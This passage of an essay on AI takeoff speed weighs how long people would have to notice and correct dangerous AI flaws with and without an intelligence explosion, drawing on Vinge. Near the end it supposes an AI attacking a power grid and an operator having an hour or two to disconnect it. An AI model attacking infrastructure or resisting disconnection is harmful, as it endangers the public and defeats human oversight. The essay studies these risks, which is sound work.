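An explosion would give people less warning. Suppose there is no explosion and the amount of thinking work that AIs do doubles every six months while people's stays the same. The AIs' share would rise from 1% to half in a little over three years. If people took the matter seriously only when the share reached 10%, they would have about 19 months left before it reached half. In a hard takeoff of 100 hours, they would have four days. Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or earthquake, and thought such a takeoff might be beyond any rational planning.

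However, an intelligence explosion could take several years, so it need not be a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff could also happen without an explosion, through copying alone. A company might put millions of copies of its first professional-level AI to work within weeks, although customers would probably take longer to trust them.

People would also have more chances to correct mistakes if AI ability stayed fixed. Suppose they need six months to find a dangerous flaw, repair it and test the result. Without an explosion, the repaired AI would be about as capable as the AIs already in use, so most of what people had learned would still apply. Taken literally, the growth figures from Chan and colleagues imply that AI software would become about 250 times more efficient during a six-month repair that began one year into an explosion. By the end of the repair, the model might no longer be in use,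 and its successors might have different flaws.

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would let researchers keep up with events as they approached the runaway. That hope is more realistic if AIs stay at a human level, because people with good tools would not have to understand increasingly intelligent minds. People would still have to cope with the AIs' speed and numbers.

Without an intelligence explosion, people would still have no extra time to respond to a single emergency, because an AI attacking a power grid works just as fast whether or not a more intelligent one will exist next year. A parliament might have several years to decide who may disconnect such an AI, but the person on duty might still have only an hour or two to do it.
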